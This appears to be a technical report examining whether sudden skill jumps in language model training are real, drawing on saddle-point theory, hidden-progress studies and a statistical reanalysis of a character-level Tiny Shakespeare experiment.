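A small sample of generated text has the same weakness as a small test. Suppose a model has 50 chances in a sample to complete a certain eight-letter word. If it gets each character right with probability 0.5, the word will appear at least once in about 18% of samples. At 0.7, it will appear in about 95%. Someone who recorded only whether the word appeared would see it go from usually missing to almost always present, although the chance of completing it on any one occasion rose only from 0.4% to 6%.

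### Widely spaced models and checkpoints

When checkpoints or model sizes are far apart, a reader can easily mistake a steep line between two points for a jump. The wide gaps don't inflate the rate of change if it is calculated correctly, because the average rate between two points can't be higher than the fastest rate between them.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that one extra weight would hardly take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy, but replies that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. The work on small tests weakens this reply, because at least some of the parts that looked flat are not. Whether finer measurements allow prediction is a separate question, and Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that they do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist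 at Northeastern University, made the related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement.

There is now considerable evidence that prediction is possible. Hu and colleagues forecast the performance of their 2.4-billion-weight model on a programming test from smaller models, and were off by only 0.05%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, worked with models of up to 17 billion weights and 12 benchmarks. They fitted accuracy *Q* to training computation *C* with

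−log Q = A / C^α

where *A* and α are positive constants for each benchmark. This is the same kind of curve as in Schaeffer and colleagues' model, with computation in place of model size. It predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within about two percentage points on average. However, Krajewski and colleagues left out results less than five points above guessing when they fitted the curve, because these were too noisy. Their success therefore shows that performance is predictable once it has started to rise, which is not quite what Wei asked for.

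### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis makes late changes look narrower than a linear axis does, and early changes look wider. In a run of 600 updates, a change between updates 230 and 250 covers 3.3% of a linear axis and 1.3% of a logarithmic axis that starts at update 1. A change between updates 10 and 100 covers 15% of the linear axis and 36% of the logarithmic axis.

Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic graph with a linear axis for size, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion weights was still there. But a linear axis, which Hong and Hong also used, is partly arbitrary too, because how steep a rise looks depends on where the run ends. If they had continued training to the 5,000th update, the same 20 updates would have covered 0.4% of the graph's width and looked like a sudden jump.

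The choice of vertical axis also affects whether gradual progress is visible. Wei reports that the curves keep their shape on a plot of the logarithm of the error rate, which he prefers to the logarithm of accuracy because accuracy is often zero. But this choice hides the improvements in dispute. When accuracy rises tenfold from 0.1% to 1%, the error rate falls only from 99.9% to 99%, so its logarithm barely changes. On a logarithmic scale for accuracy, the same change is a tenfold step. Schaeffer and colleagues used that scale for their larger arithmetic tests, which made the small models' progress visible.

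### The assumption of a smooth loss

Schaeffer and colleagues show how a smooth change in per-token probability can look abrupt. Their model assumes that the probability changes smoothly, so they do not show that this is always true. They also say that large language models may have some genuinely emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of the earlier reports.

The measurements by Wei and colleagues fit this modest version well. On all six BIG-Bench tasks they checked, the loss was already improving while the main score stayed near the level of guessing, so the flat part of the graph did hide progress. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the scale where the score started to rise sharply, and all-or-nothing scoring can't produce such an "elbow" in the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal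 workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous measures.

A steep rise in a score is therefore poor evidence either way. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make a similar point in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, where they consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They would look instead for a simpler description of the network that predicts its behaviour without referring to individual weights.

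The formula for a single word's probability does not include time, so it cannot show how suddenly the model starts producing the word. If the per-character probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the probability of producing "you" rises from 12.5% to 86%, whether this takes 20 updates or 2,000.

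## The case that many small updates add up to a real jump

If multiplying the probabilities of several characters can't explain how fast "you" appears, the model's predictions must be improving quickly, even though each update changes every weight only a little. This can happen because the effect of one weight depends on the others. A small change to a weight may have almost no effect early in training but a large effect later, once the weights that multiply it have grown.

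### Two weights multiplied together

The simplest network with this property has two weights in a row. One multiplies the input by *a* and the next multiplies the result by *b*, so the whole network multiplies its input by w = ab. If the correct multiplier is *s*, training has to reduce the error

E = ½(s − ab)²

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how strongly the error responds to it. With very small steps, training time *t* is practically continuous, and

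da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, so two small weights both move slowly. The speed of their product is

dw/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − w)

If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2w and

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

The product grows slowly at first because *w* is small, and slowly at the end because s − w is small. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. If *w* starts at w₀, then

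w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

This is an S-shaped curve with a steepness of 2*s* and its midpoint at t = ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). When *s* is 1, the midpoint comes at about 4.6 if *w* starts at 0.0001 and at about 6.9 if it starts at 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 in both cases. A smaller starting weight therefore delays the rise without making it steeper.

By comparison, a network with only one weight follows dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the start and has no plateau. When *s* is 1, its rise from 10% to 90% also takes 2.2 units of time. Multiplying two weights together doesn't speed up the rise, but it adds a period beforehand in which almost nothing seems to happen.

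The table shows the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.01, so 100 updates correspond to one unit of time. Both weights start at 0.01.

| Update | Each weight | Product *w* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

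After 200 updates the error has fallen by only 1%, but each weight is seven times its original size. While *w* is far below its target, da/dt is close to s × a, so both weights grow by about 1% per update throughout the plateau. No special event at update 350 triggers the rise, and no weight ever moves by more than 0.004 in one update.

### Escape from a saddle point

If both weights were exactly zero, neither would change, because each changes at a rate proportional to the other. From there, the error falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, because their product is then negative. Mathematicians call this a saddle point because the error surface curves down in one direction and up in another, like a mountain pass. A network with small starting weights begins close to a saddle point, and the plateau is the time it takes to move away.

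A network's loss can fall the whole time it passes a saddle point, whereas the energy barrier that Hong and Hong proposed would require the loss to rise first. The lack of any rise in their loss is therefore no evidence against a saddle point.

Larger networks must learn many relationships between input and output. Saxe and colleagues showed that in a linear network with one hidden layer and suitable starting weights, each relationship follows its own S-curve. The time needed to learn a relationship is inversely proportional to its strength *s*, so the network learns strong relationships first. With *w* starting at 0.0001 again, a relationship a quarter as strong reaches its midpoint at about 15.6 instead of 4.6, and its rise takes four times as long. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a simulated nonlinear network, but they cautioned that the match probably depends on the task.

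### How long the wait can be

With two weights, the wait grows only logarithmically as the starting size shrinks. Making w₀ a hundred times smaller adds 2.3 to the wait, about as long as the rise takes. In Karpathy's name generator, the weights start at a typical size of 0.08. Two of them multiplied together would reach 10% of the target at 1.4 and take another 2.2 to reach 90%, so there would hardly be a plateau before the rise.

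A third weight changes this. If w = a³, then da/dt = a²(s − a³), so each weight's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, and small weights barely grow. The waits for s = 1 are as follows.

| Weights multiplied | Time to reach 10%, starting at 0.08 | Time to reach 10%, starting at 0.01 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 98 | 2.0 |

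With three weights that start at 0.01, the rise takes up about 2% of the time, which anyone would call sudden.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a similar rule for networks with several nonlinear layers. What matters is *r*, the number of layers whose weights start at a small size ε. The first plateau lasts for a time proportional to

- a constant that does not depend on ε, if r = 1
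- log(1/ε), if r = 2
- (1/ε)^(r−2), if r is 3 or more

Attention also contains products of this kind, although their networks have no attention heads. A head's queries and keys determine how it weights a third set of numbers, the values, so changing the query weights has little effect while the key and value weights are small.

However, these results are for plain gradient descent, and most developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. With Adam, a tiny gradient can produce a step of normal length if it keeps pointing the same way, which would remove most of the plateau in the two-weight network. So we can't apply the theory to a real transformer by plugging in its starting weights.

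### From one saddle point to the next

A large network can pass several saddle points in a row, with a plateau near each and a drop in the loss between them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why this happens in many kinds of network, including simplified attention. A network with ten attention heads can behave as if it had one, for example if the other nine have zero weights. If that one head is set to the best solution for a one-head network, the gradient of the ten-head network is also zero. This is usually a saddle point, because using a second head would reduce the loss further. Training stays near it until another head has grown large enough to reduce the loss noticeably.

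Heads tend to join one at a time because small differences between them grow. Suppose two units each grow at a rate equal to the square of their size, and start at 0.010 and 0.011. When the larger one reaches 1, the other is at about 0.1, so a 10% difference has become tenfold. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a similar alternation in two-layer networks, where inactive neurons approach activation during each plateau in the loss, and each drop in the loss reflects a newly learned feature.

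A single drop can bring in several features. Rawal and DeWeese found that when the target contained several features and the network had a single output, all the features left the first saddle point together. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in another common type of deep network, a few directions in the deeper layers dominate the best way out of the first saddle point, so a change can involve many weights and still have a simple structure.

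The theory is most complete for simple networks. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in these networks, training stays near each saddle point for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting size. It then moves to the next saddle point in a time that does not depend on the starting size, just as the rise took 2.2 in both examples above. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody had proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

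Not all networks behave this way. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and that networks that start with large weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle. Adding heads to their simplified attention model also shortened the plateaus, because the heads' starting sizes were then closer together. So knowing that a network multiplies weights together isn't enough to predict a jump.

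### Hidden progress in parity and modular addition

The two-weight network makes visible progress in its weights while its error stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found the same thing in networks trained on parity. In this task, the network receives a row of *n* random bits and has to say whether the number of 1s among *k* of them is odd or even, without being told which *k* bits count. The task is hard because knowing only some of the *k* bits doesn't help. If three bits count and the network knows two of them, it still does no better than guessing.

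Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on fresh examples. In most of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. In a million runs, they saw no early successes, which a blind search for the right bits would sometimes produce. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. During the plateau, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value kept growing.

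The mechanism has been proved for one idealised network, which multiplies *k* sums together, each over its own group of bits. Only one bit in each group matters. The weight on that bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the corresponding weights in the other groups, as in the three-weight example but with *k* weights. With three or more groups, the share of training time before the error falls below 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

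This is strong evidence that steady changes in the weights can produce an abrupt change in performance, but parity is an extreme case. In English, knowing one earlier letter already helps a lot in predicting the next. The plateau also depended on the network. In two of the designs Barak and colleagues tried, the error fell steadily from the start.

Hong and Hong cited work on grokking by Nanda and colleagues as a parallel to their own. Nanda and colleagues could follow hidden progress in more detail because they had worked out how their network adds two numbers modulo 113. It turns each number into a position on a circle, combines the two rotations and reads the answer off the result, using five different frequencies. The researchers tracked this method with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the parts at those five frequencies. The excluded loss is the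 loss on the training sums when those parts are removed.

| Passes through the training data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The test loss fell suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers |

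The network had learned the general method well before the test loss fell. The loss fell when weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers that were interfering with that method. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or something similar.

Word formation is not a case of grokking, so it has no equivalent of this last phase. Hidden progress is also hard to look for in practice. Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track, and they could not use their measures to predict when the jump would come.

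### A plateau in a small transformer

The study of abrupt learning by Gopalani and Hu comes closer to language models, because it concerns a transformer that predicts a sequence one token at a time. To add neighbouring numbers, it has to look at the right pair for each answer. The attention progress measure is the share of attention that goes to the correct positions:

APM = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the correct pairs) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

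Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The formula uses absolute values because these weights can be negative. Gopalani and Hu left out the softmax that normally makes attention weights positive, since earlier work had suggested that softmax causes plateaus. They got similar results when they put it back, and also with more layers and heads.

During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, which was the easy part of the task, but for the rest it mostly repeated the same number. Gopalani and Hu measured how often an output equals the next one. This frequency rose to about 0.8 within the first 50 updates, compared with about 0.06 in the correct answers. The untrained network repeated itself far less, so training produces this early repetition bias.

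The hidden states, the lists of numbers from which the network computes each output, had become almost the same at different output positions. Gopalani and Hu compared the directions of these states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity rose to about 0.95 across all output positions except the first. The similarity appeared after the attention layer but not before it. If attention mixes the earlier numbers in nearly the same way at every position, the network has little basis for producing different outputs.

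Between updates 50 and 150, the repetition and the similarity fell as attention shifted towards the correct positions. The model was trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, so few weights can have moved by much more than 0.01 over these 100 updates. Small changes across the network were therefore enough to reorganise its attention, and the loss dropped sharply afterwards.

The timing alone doesn't show that attention was holding the network back, so Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer and increased repetition.

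This shows that attention matters, but giving a network ten times as much attention on the right positions also gives it part of the answer. In a more specific experiment, Gopalani and Hu took the attention weights and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) from a finished network, fixed them, and trained everything else from scratch. The significant plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead fixed just the embeddings or the network's other main component, a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Learning which positions to attend to was therefore the bottleneck, while learning to add was comparatively quick.

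*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same bottleneck in a different task, where each output depends on a few input bits. Each jump in the loss came when the network learned which bits mattered for one output. Adding a bias towards the right attention pattern made learning immediate.

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is so slow to learn. They note that saddle points are a natural candidate, but that the existing proofs for transformers require simplified attention and extremely small starting weights. Their plateau also appeared with Adam, so tiny gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The plateau also depended on the task, and was very brief when the network only had to copy or reverse a sequence. When every answer was a repeat of the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau, though the accuracy had a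 small one.

### Early repetition in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu looked for a similar effect in real language models by examining early checkpoints of four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. They gave each model 100 science questions and had it generate eight tokens per question. Before training, the average similarity between the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps, it rose above 0.9 in all four models. The similarity was about the same when the models sampled their answers instead of using greedy decoding.

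The tested version of OLMo-2, another openly released model, has 7 billion weights. Its similarity fell from about 0.93 at its earliest checkpoint (step 150) to 0.43 at the next (step 600).

Together with the repeated tokens in Pythia's early output, these checks confirm that two symptoms of the plateau also occur in large models trained on ordinary text. They don't show that the cause is the same, because Gopalani and Hu did not change the attention of Pythia or OLMo during training, and ordinary text has no known correct attention pattern to compare with.

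### From attention patterns to words

Until an attention head provides information about the letter before the "o", a model gives "u" the same average probability after "yo", "to" and "no". With that information, it can raise the probability after "yo" and lower it after "to" and "no". The same ability would help with many words, so if the model learned it quickly, many of them could appear at about the same time.

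There is some evidence that transformers learn to use earlier tokens in stages. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the three before it. The loss plateaued at the levels that the best predictors using fewer tokens could reach. They proved that in a simplified transformer, the gradient is almost zero at these points. A model that ignores the earlier tokens has already made the best use of the recent ones, and small changes to its weights only alter how it uses those, so it gets almost no signal that looking further back would help.

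The experiment closest to spelling is by Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. In their artificial language, each token depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four, and the nearest group has the most influence. They trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads. By step 60, all three heads concentrated on the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head concentrated on a different group. Yüksel and colleagues also trained models limited to the last 4 or 8 tokens. The full model's predictions first resembled the 4-token model's, then the 8-token model's, before it learned to use all 12 tokens.

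This is a plausible model of how "yo" becomes "you", but there are important differences. In the task that Varre and colleagues used, every sequence follows a new random rule, which the transformer has to work out from the sequence itself. English spelling stays the same throughout Tiny Shakespeare, so a model can store it in its weights. In the experiment by Yüksel and colleagues, the stages were distinct because each group of tokens mattered much more than the next. When they made the groups more equal, the stages began to merge.

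No one has yet measured any of this in the Tiny Shakespeare model, though it would be fairly easy to do. Someone could take closely spaced checkpoints and compare the probability of "u" after "yo" with its probability after "to". If the two stayed almost equal until about step 230 and then separated within 20 steps, that would be good evidence of a real jump. It would also help to record how much attention each head gives to the previous letter.

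Hong and Hong's published data are less informative. Their loss curve has no plateau of the kind Varre and colleagues found. This makes a single large escape from a saddle point unlikely, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) points out that many smaller jumps at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

The repeated fragments in the early text ("th, th, th") look like the repetition bias that Gopalani and Hu found, but they could have a simpler cause. If a model uses only the current character and always picks the most probable next one, each character is always followed by the same one. With 65 possible characters, such a model must start repeating itself within 65 characters, even if its hidden states are all different.

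## Whether the word statistics show more than steady improvement

Hong and Hong also counted the correct and incorrect words in each 21-word window of the generated text and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A more basic comparison is with a null model whose spelling improves at a steady rate. The null model below and the results derived from it are original to this report.

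### One variance behind both dispersion curves

If every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, a window with *C* correct words has 21 − *C* incorrect ones. Subtracting a number from 21 doesn't change how much it varies, so the two counts have exactly the same variance σ². If μ is the mean number of correct words, the two dispersions are

D(correct) = σ² / μ

D(incorrect) = σ² / (21 − μ)

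Anyone who knows μ can calculate one curve from the other, so the bends in both curves between steps 230 and 250 count as a single observation.

Now suppose that each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of correct words then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 21 tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is 21p and its variance is 21p(1 − p), so

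D(correct) = 1 − p

D(incorrect) = p

Early in training, *p* is close to 0, so dispersion is near 1 for correct words and near 0 for incorrect words. Late in training, these values are reversed. Hong and Hong call this the "dispersion flip" and treat it as the defining mark of the transition, but improved spelling produces the flip whether the improvement is gradual or sudden.

| Chance that a word is correct | D, correct words | D, incorrect words | KL, correct words | KL, incorrect words |
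|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.003 |

The paper interprets the low dispersion of correct words at the end of training as a sign of "regular, structured usage", but the dispersion falls because errors become rare, whatever order the words are in. Every window cut from Tiny Shakespeare itself has 21 correct words, so the dispersion across windows is 0, and shuffling all the words would leave it at 0.

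The Poisson distribution has no upper limit, but a window of 21 words can contain at most 21 correct ones. When 90% of words are correct, the Poisson distribution with the same mean gives a 27% chance of more than 21 correct words in the window. Real counts at that stage are therefore bound to look unusually regular by comparison.

The binomial distribution is a better baseline, and the sum of the two dispersions can be used to test it. This sum equals the observed variance divided by the binomial variance. If each word is correct independently, with the same *p* throughout the sample, the sum is 1 at every stage of training. A sum above 1 means that correct words cluster in some windows, and a sum below 1 means that they are more evenly spaced than independent words.

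### Why the KL divergence takes off

The last two columns of the table use a formula from Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*. For *n* words per window, the KL divergence of the binomial distribution from the Poisson is

KL = −(p + ln(1 − p)) / 2 + p² / (12(1 − p)n) + …

The table gives the first term, which is also the result of treating both distributions as bell curves. For incorrect words, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. The approximation is good enough here, since even in the most extreme case, adding up the exact probabilities for 21 words gives 0.75 instead of 0.70.

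The null model therefore reproduces the main shape of both KL curves. The curve for correct words stays low and then climbs, while the curve for incorrect words falls towards zero. The first term also equals (D − 1 − ln D)/2, so if words are independent, the KL divergence adds almost no information beyond the dispersion. Hong and Hong's argument that the two measures are not "mathematically redundant" is true in general, but the measures give different information only where the words are not independent.

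The KL divergence also makes a steady improvement look steep. Its slope with respect to *p* is about p/(2(1 − p)), which is 0.06 when *p* is 0.1 and 4.5 when *p* is 0.9, so the same small gain in spelling moves the curve 81 times as much at 0.9 as at 0.1. Because a continuous measure can still make gradual progress look sudden, using one does not by itself answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to all-or-nothing scores.

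### Longer words from better spelling

The null model needs one more assumption to cover word length. Suppose the model attempts words of one to five letters equally often, and each letter keeps the word on course with probability *q*. A word of *L* letters then succeeds with probability q^L, as in the earlier formula for answers of several tokens. The mean length of the correct words is

mean length = Σ L q^L / Σ q^L

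where both sums run over lengths 1 to 5.

| q | Mean length of correct words | Share of words correct | D, correct words | D, incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The mixture of attempted lengths is the same in every row. The average length of correct words rises only because long words gain more from better spelling than short ones do. This rise is close to the experiment's increase from 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the same increase in *q* also produces the change in dispersion.

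The assumption of equal attempts is crude. Also, *q* covers every letter that can lead to a real word, while the loss depends on the probability of the exact next character. After "t", for example, the letters "o", "h" and "r" can all lead to real words, but only one of them comes next in a given passage. So *q* can be much higher than the 9% to 23% that the loss in Tao Hong's earlier run implied.

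### The speed of the change

The null model shows which changes occur together as spelling improves, but not how many updates they take. A real jump in *p* would therefore produce the same patterns as a slow rise.

Mean word length is the most useful measure of speed because changes in *q* produce only modest changes in it. Raising *q* by 0.1 increases the mean by at most about 0.25 letters. A rise from 1.5 to 2.5 letters requires *q* to rise from about 0.35 to about 0.77. If that happened within 20 updates, and the text came from sampling, the model's predictions changed quickly.

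But a change of that size should also be visible in the loss. Suppose the model moved probability from letters that cannot continue a real word to letters that can, dividing it in proportion to their existing probabilities. The probability of the correct next letter would rise 2.2-fold, and the loss on those letters would fall by about 0.8. In Tao Hong's earlier run, the loss fell by 1.0 between steps 100 and 1,000, so a fall of nearly that much within 20 steps would be hard to miss. Hong and Hong report that the transition is not apparent in their loss curves.

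This mismatch has several possible explanations. The rise in word length may have taken much longer than 20 updates, which would fit the fact that the number of different correct words grew fastest up to about step 400. Greedy decoding may have turned a small change in the probabilities into a large change in the text. Or the model may have moved probability mostly to letters that spell a real word but not the right one, which would improve the word counts more than the loss. This last explanation is the least likely because training raises the probability of the exact next letter.

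### The peak in misspellings

A steady rise in *p* makes incorrect words rarer, so it can't explain on its own why the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250. That number depends on how many incorrect words the model writes in total and how often it repeats them. At five characters per word, including the space, a sample of 30,000 characters has about 6,000 words. The two factors might change as follows.

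| Stage | Misspelled words | Share that are different from each other | Different misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5,400 | 5% | 270 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Late | 600 | 50% | 300 |

Errors fall and variety rises throughout, yet the product of the two peaks in the middle. These figures are invented, but there is good evidence that language models start with very little variety. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million weights and generated text at many checkpoints. At step 100, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". The low sampling temperature of 0.3 made the repetition worse, but the models clearly became more varied as they improved.

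Gopalani and Hu found low variety even in a task where the correct output never had the same number twice in a row. A small transformer had to give the running total of a list of numbers. Early in training, its output had no consecutive repeats either, but it still consisted of only a few different numbers.

The order in which models learn to use context suggests why misspellings would multiply. Chang and colleagues compared their models with n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. Around step 1,000, the predictions were closest to plain token frequencies. They were later closest to models that use one preceding token, then two, three and four. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) also found an early stage close to plain word frequencies in all four of its models. If a character-level model goes through similar stages, it would first repeat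 a few common fragments. It would then produce many word-like strings, most of them wrong, before it could use enough context to spell. That is a kind of exploration, as Hong and Hong propose, but the model's predictions improve at every stage.

### The brief reversal in dispersion

The dispersion of correct words returned to about 1 between steps 230 and 250 before settling at a lower level. Hong and Hong describe this change inconsistently. In one passage they call it a "temporary dip" towards 1, which implies that the dispersion had been above 1. In another, they say it rose to 1 from a sub-Poisson level (below 1).

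Chance could explain a small reversal, such as a move in the dispersion from 0.95 to 1, but is unlikely to explain a large one, such as a move from 0.5 to 1. A sample of 6,000 words has about 286 windows, so the dispersion has a random error of about 8% in one run and 4% in the average of five.

If the dispersion rose, the null model can explain the rise only if *p* fell for a while. But then the KL divergence should also have fallen, and Hong and Hong report that it peaked. So the correct words were probably not independent in this period.

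Greedy loops could produce this combination. Suppose half the words are correct in most of the text, so that D is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.10. Now let a fraction *f* of the windows contain nothing but "th, th, th". The dispersion becomes

D(correct) = 0.5 + 10.5f

If one window in 21 is a loop, D is exactly 1. The KL divergence rises to about 0.39, because a window with no correct words is extremely unlikely under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. Loops in less than 5% of the text would therefore make the spacing look random by D but far from random by KL divergence. D would fall again once the model stopped getting stuck.

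In this example, the two dispersions would sum to about 1.9, instead of the 1 that independent words give. If the whole text were a single loop of alternating correct and incorrect words, the sum would be about 0.05. Adding the two published curves would therefore be an easy first check. Reading the text itself would be better, since a window full of "th" is easy to recognise.

### Whether the model crossed a barrier

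Hong and Hong regard the peak in misspellings and the reversal in dispersion as signs that the model had to cross a barrier. They base this on the theory of grokking in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023), and describe training time as one of the things that can drive the transition. But Rubin and colleagues studied networks at equilibrium, after training with added noise until their statistics had settled. Their controls were the amount of data, the noise and network width.

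Rubin and colleagues' theory tracks how closely each neuron's weights match a pattern in the task. Below a critical point, the most probable match is zero. At the critical point, two other values become just as probable, and for a while some neurons match the pattern while others do not. They compare this to droplets of water in vapour. Hong and Hong see a similar mixture in text that is partly fragments and partly words. However, all 30,000 characters in a sample come from the same weights, so the mixture shows that the model does better after some strings than after others, not that the network is divided between two states.

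The barrier in this theory is in the negative logarithm of the probability of the weights, which depends on their size and on how well they fit the data. A greater variety of misspellings does not measure that quantity. Whether the theory explains grokking is also disputed. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes later work in which the number of accessible states did not collapse between memorisation and generalisation, and the training loss fell throughout.

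The smooth loss curves are evidence against a barrier in the loss itself, since crossing one means passing through points of higher loss, as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) explains. *MiniGPT* (2026), which trained a smaller character-level transformer on the same text, also reports a steady fall in training loss, from about 4.20 to 1.53 over 3,000 steps. A very small or brief rise could still be hidden by noise or missed between measurements.

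Training also does not have to cross a region of high loss to find a better solution. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews evidence that paths of consistently low loss often connect separate solutions, even where the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. It also cites a proof that such a path always exists in one class of networks with far more weights than the data require, though the proof does not cover transformers.

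Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that does cross a barrier. They trained a three-layer linear network to learn two features, with a penalty on large weights. Starting from random weights, it learned both in about 10 passes through the data. To trap it, they first trained it under a stronger penalty that left it with only one feature, and then relaxed the penalty. It stayed trapped for about 5,500 passes before it suddenly learned the second feature.

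In this network, the barrier comes from the penalty, which at first rises faster than the prediction error falls as the missing feature begins to grow. The prediction error therefore doesn't have to rise during the escape, so this kind of barrier can exist even if the loss curve has no bump. But the error in this network stayed on a long plateau before the escape and then dropped abruptly, while the loss in the Shakespeare experiment showed no such plateau or drop. The Shakespeare model also started from random weights, and in the experiment by Ersoy and Wiesner, networks that started from random weights did not get trapped.

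They also provide a test that would suit the Shakespeare model. Random differences between batches of training data are what eventually push a trapped network over the barrier, and larger batches average these differences out. The mean escape time τ follows

ln τ = ln τ₀ + E / T, with T proportional to (learning rate) / (batch size)

where *E* is the effective height of the barrier and τ₀ is a constant. Doubling the batch size doubles the second term. If the barrier had made the wait 100 times as long as τ₀, it would now make it 10,000 times as long. Without a barrier, larger batches should hardly delay learning at all, and might speed it up. Repeating the experiment with batches of 32, 64 and 128 passages at the same learning rate would show which is closer to the truth. The formula is for plain gradient descent, so with Adam the exact factor could differ.

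Some predictions can get worse for a while without any barrier. Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens often rose and fell suddenly while the overall loss declined smoothly, and that these changes were similar across training runs. For example, when a model learns which letters usually follow "t", its predictions improve on average, but it lowers the probability of "w", so "two" becomes less likely until the model can use more context.

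### The missing measurement

All the statistics in the Shakespeare experiment come from text that the model generated, so they depend on the decoding method and the model's earlier mistakes as well as its predictions. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to each correct character at fixed positions in held-out text, such as the "o", the "u" and the closing space of every "you", would isolate the predictions. Each prediction would be based on the correct preceding text, so loops and temperature would have no effect.

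*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) comes close to testing this. It compares the probabilities a model gives to a real word and an invented one at checkpoints during training. A character-level model with 85 million weights gave the real word the higher probability in 96% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the test. However, the test records only which word is more probable, so the result for a pair can flip suddenly even if the probabilities change gradually. It also combines the probabilities of all the characters in a word, so it doesn't show whether the model had trouble with a particular letter or with the space.

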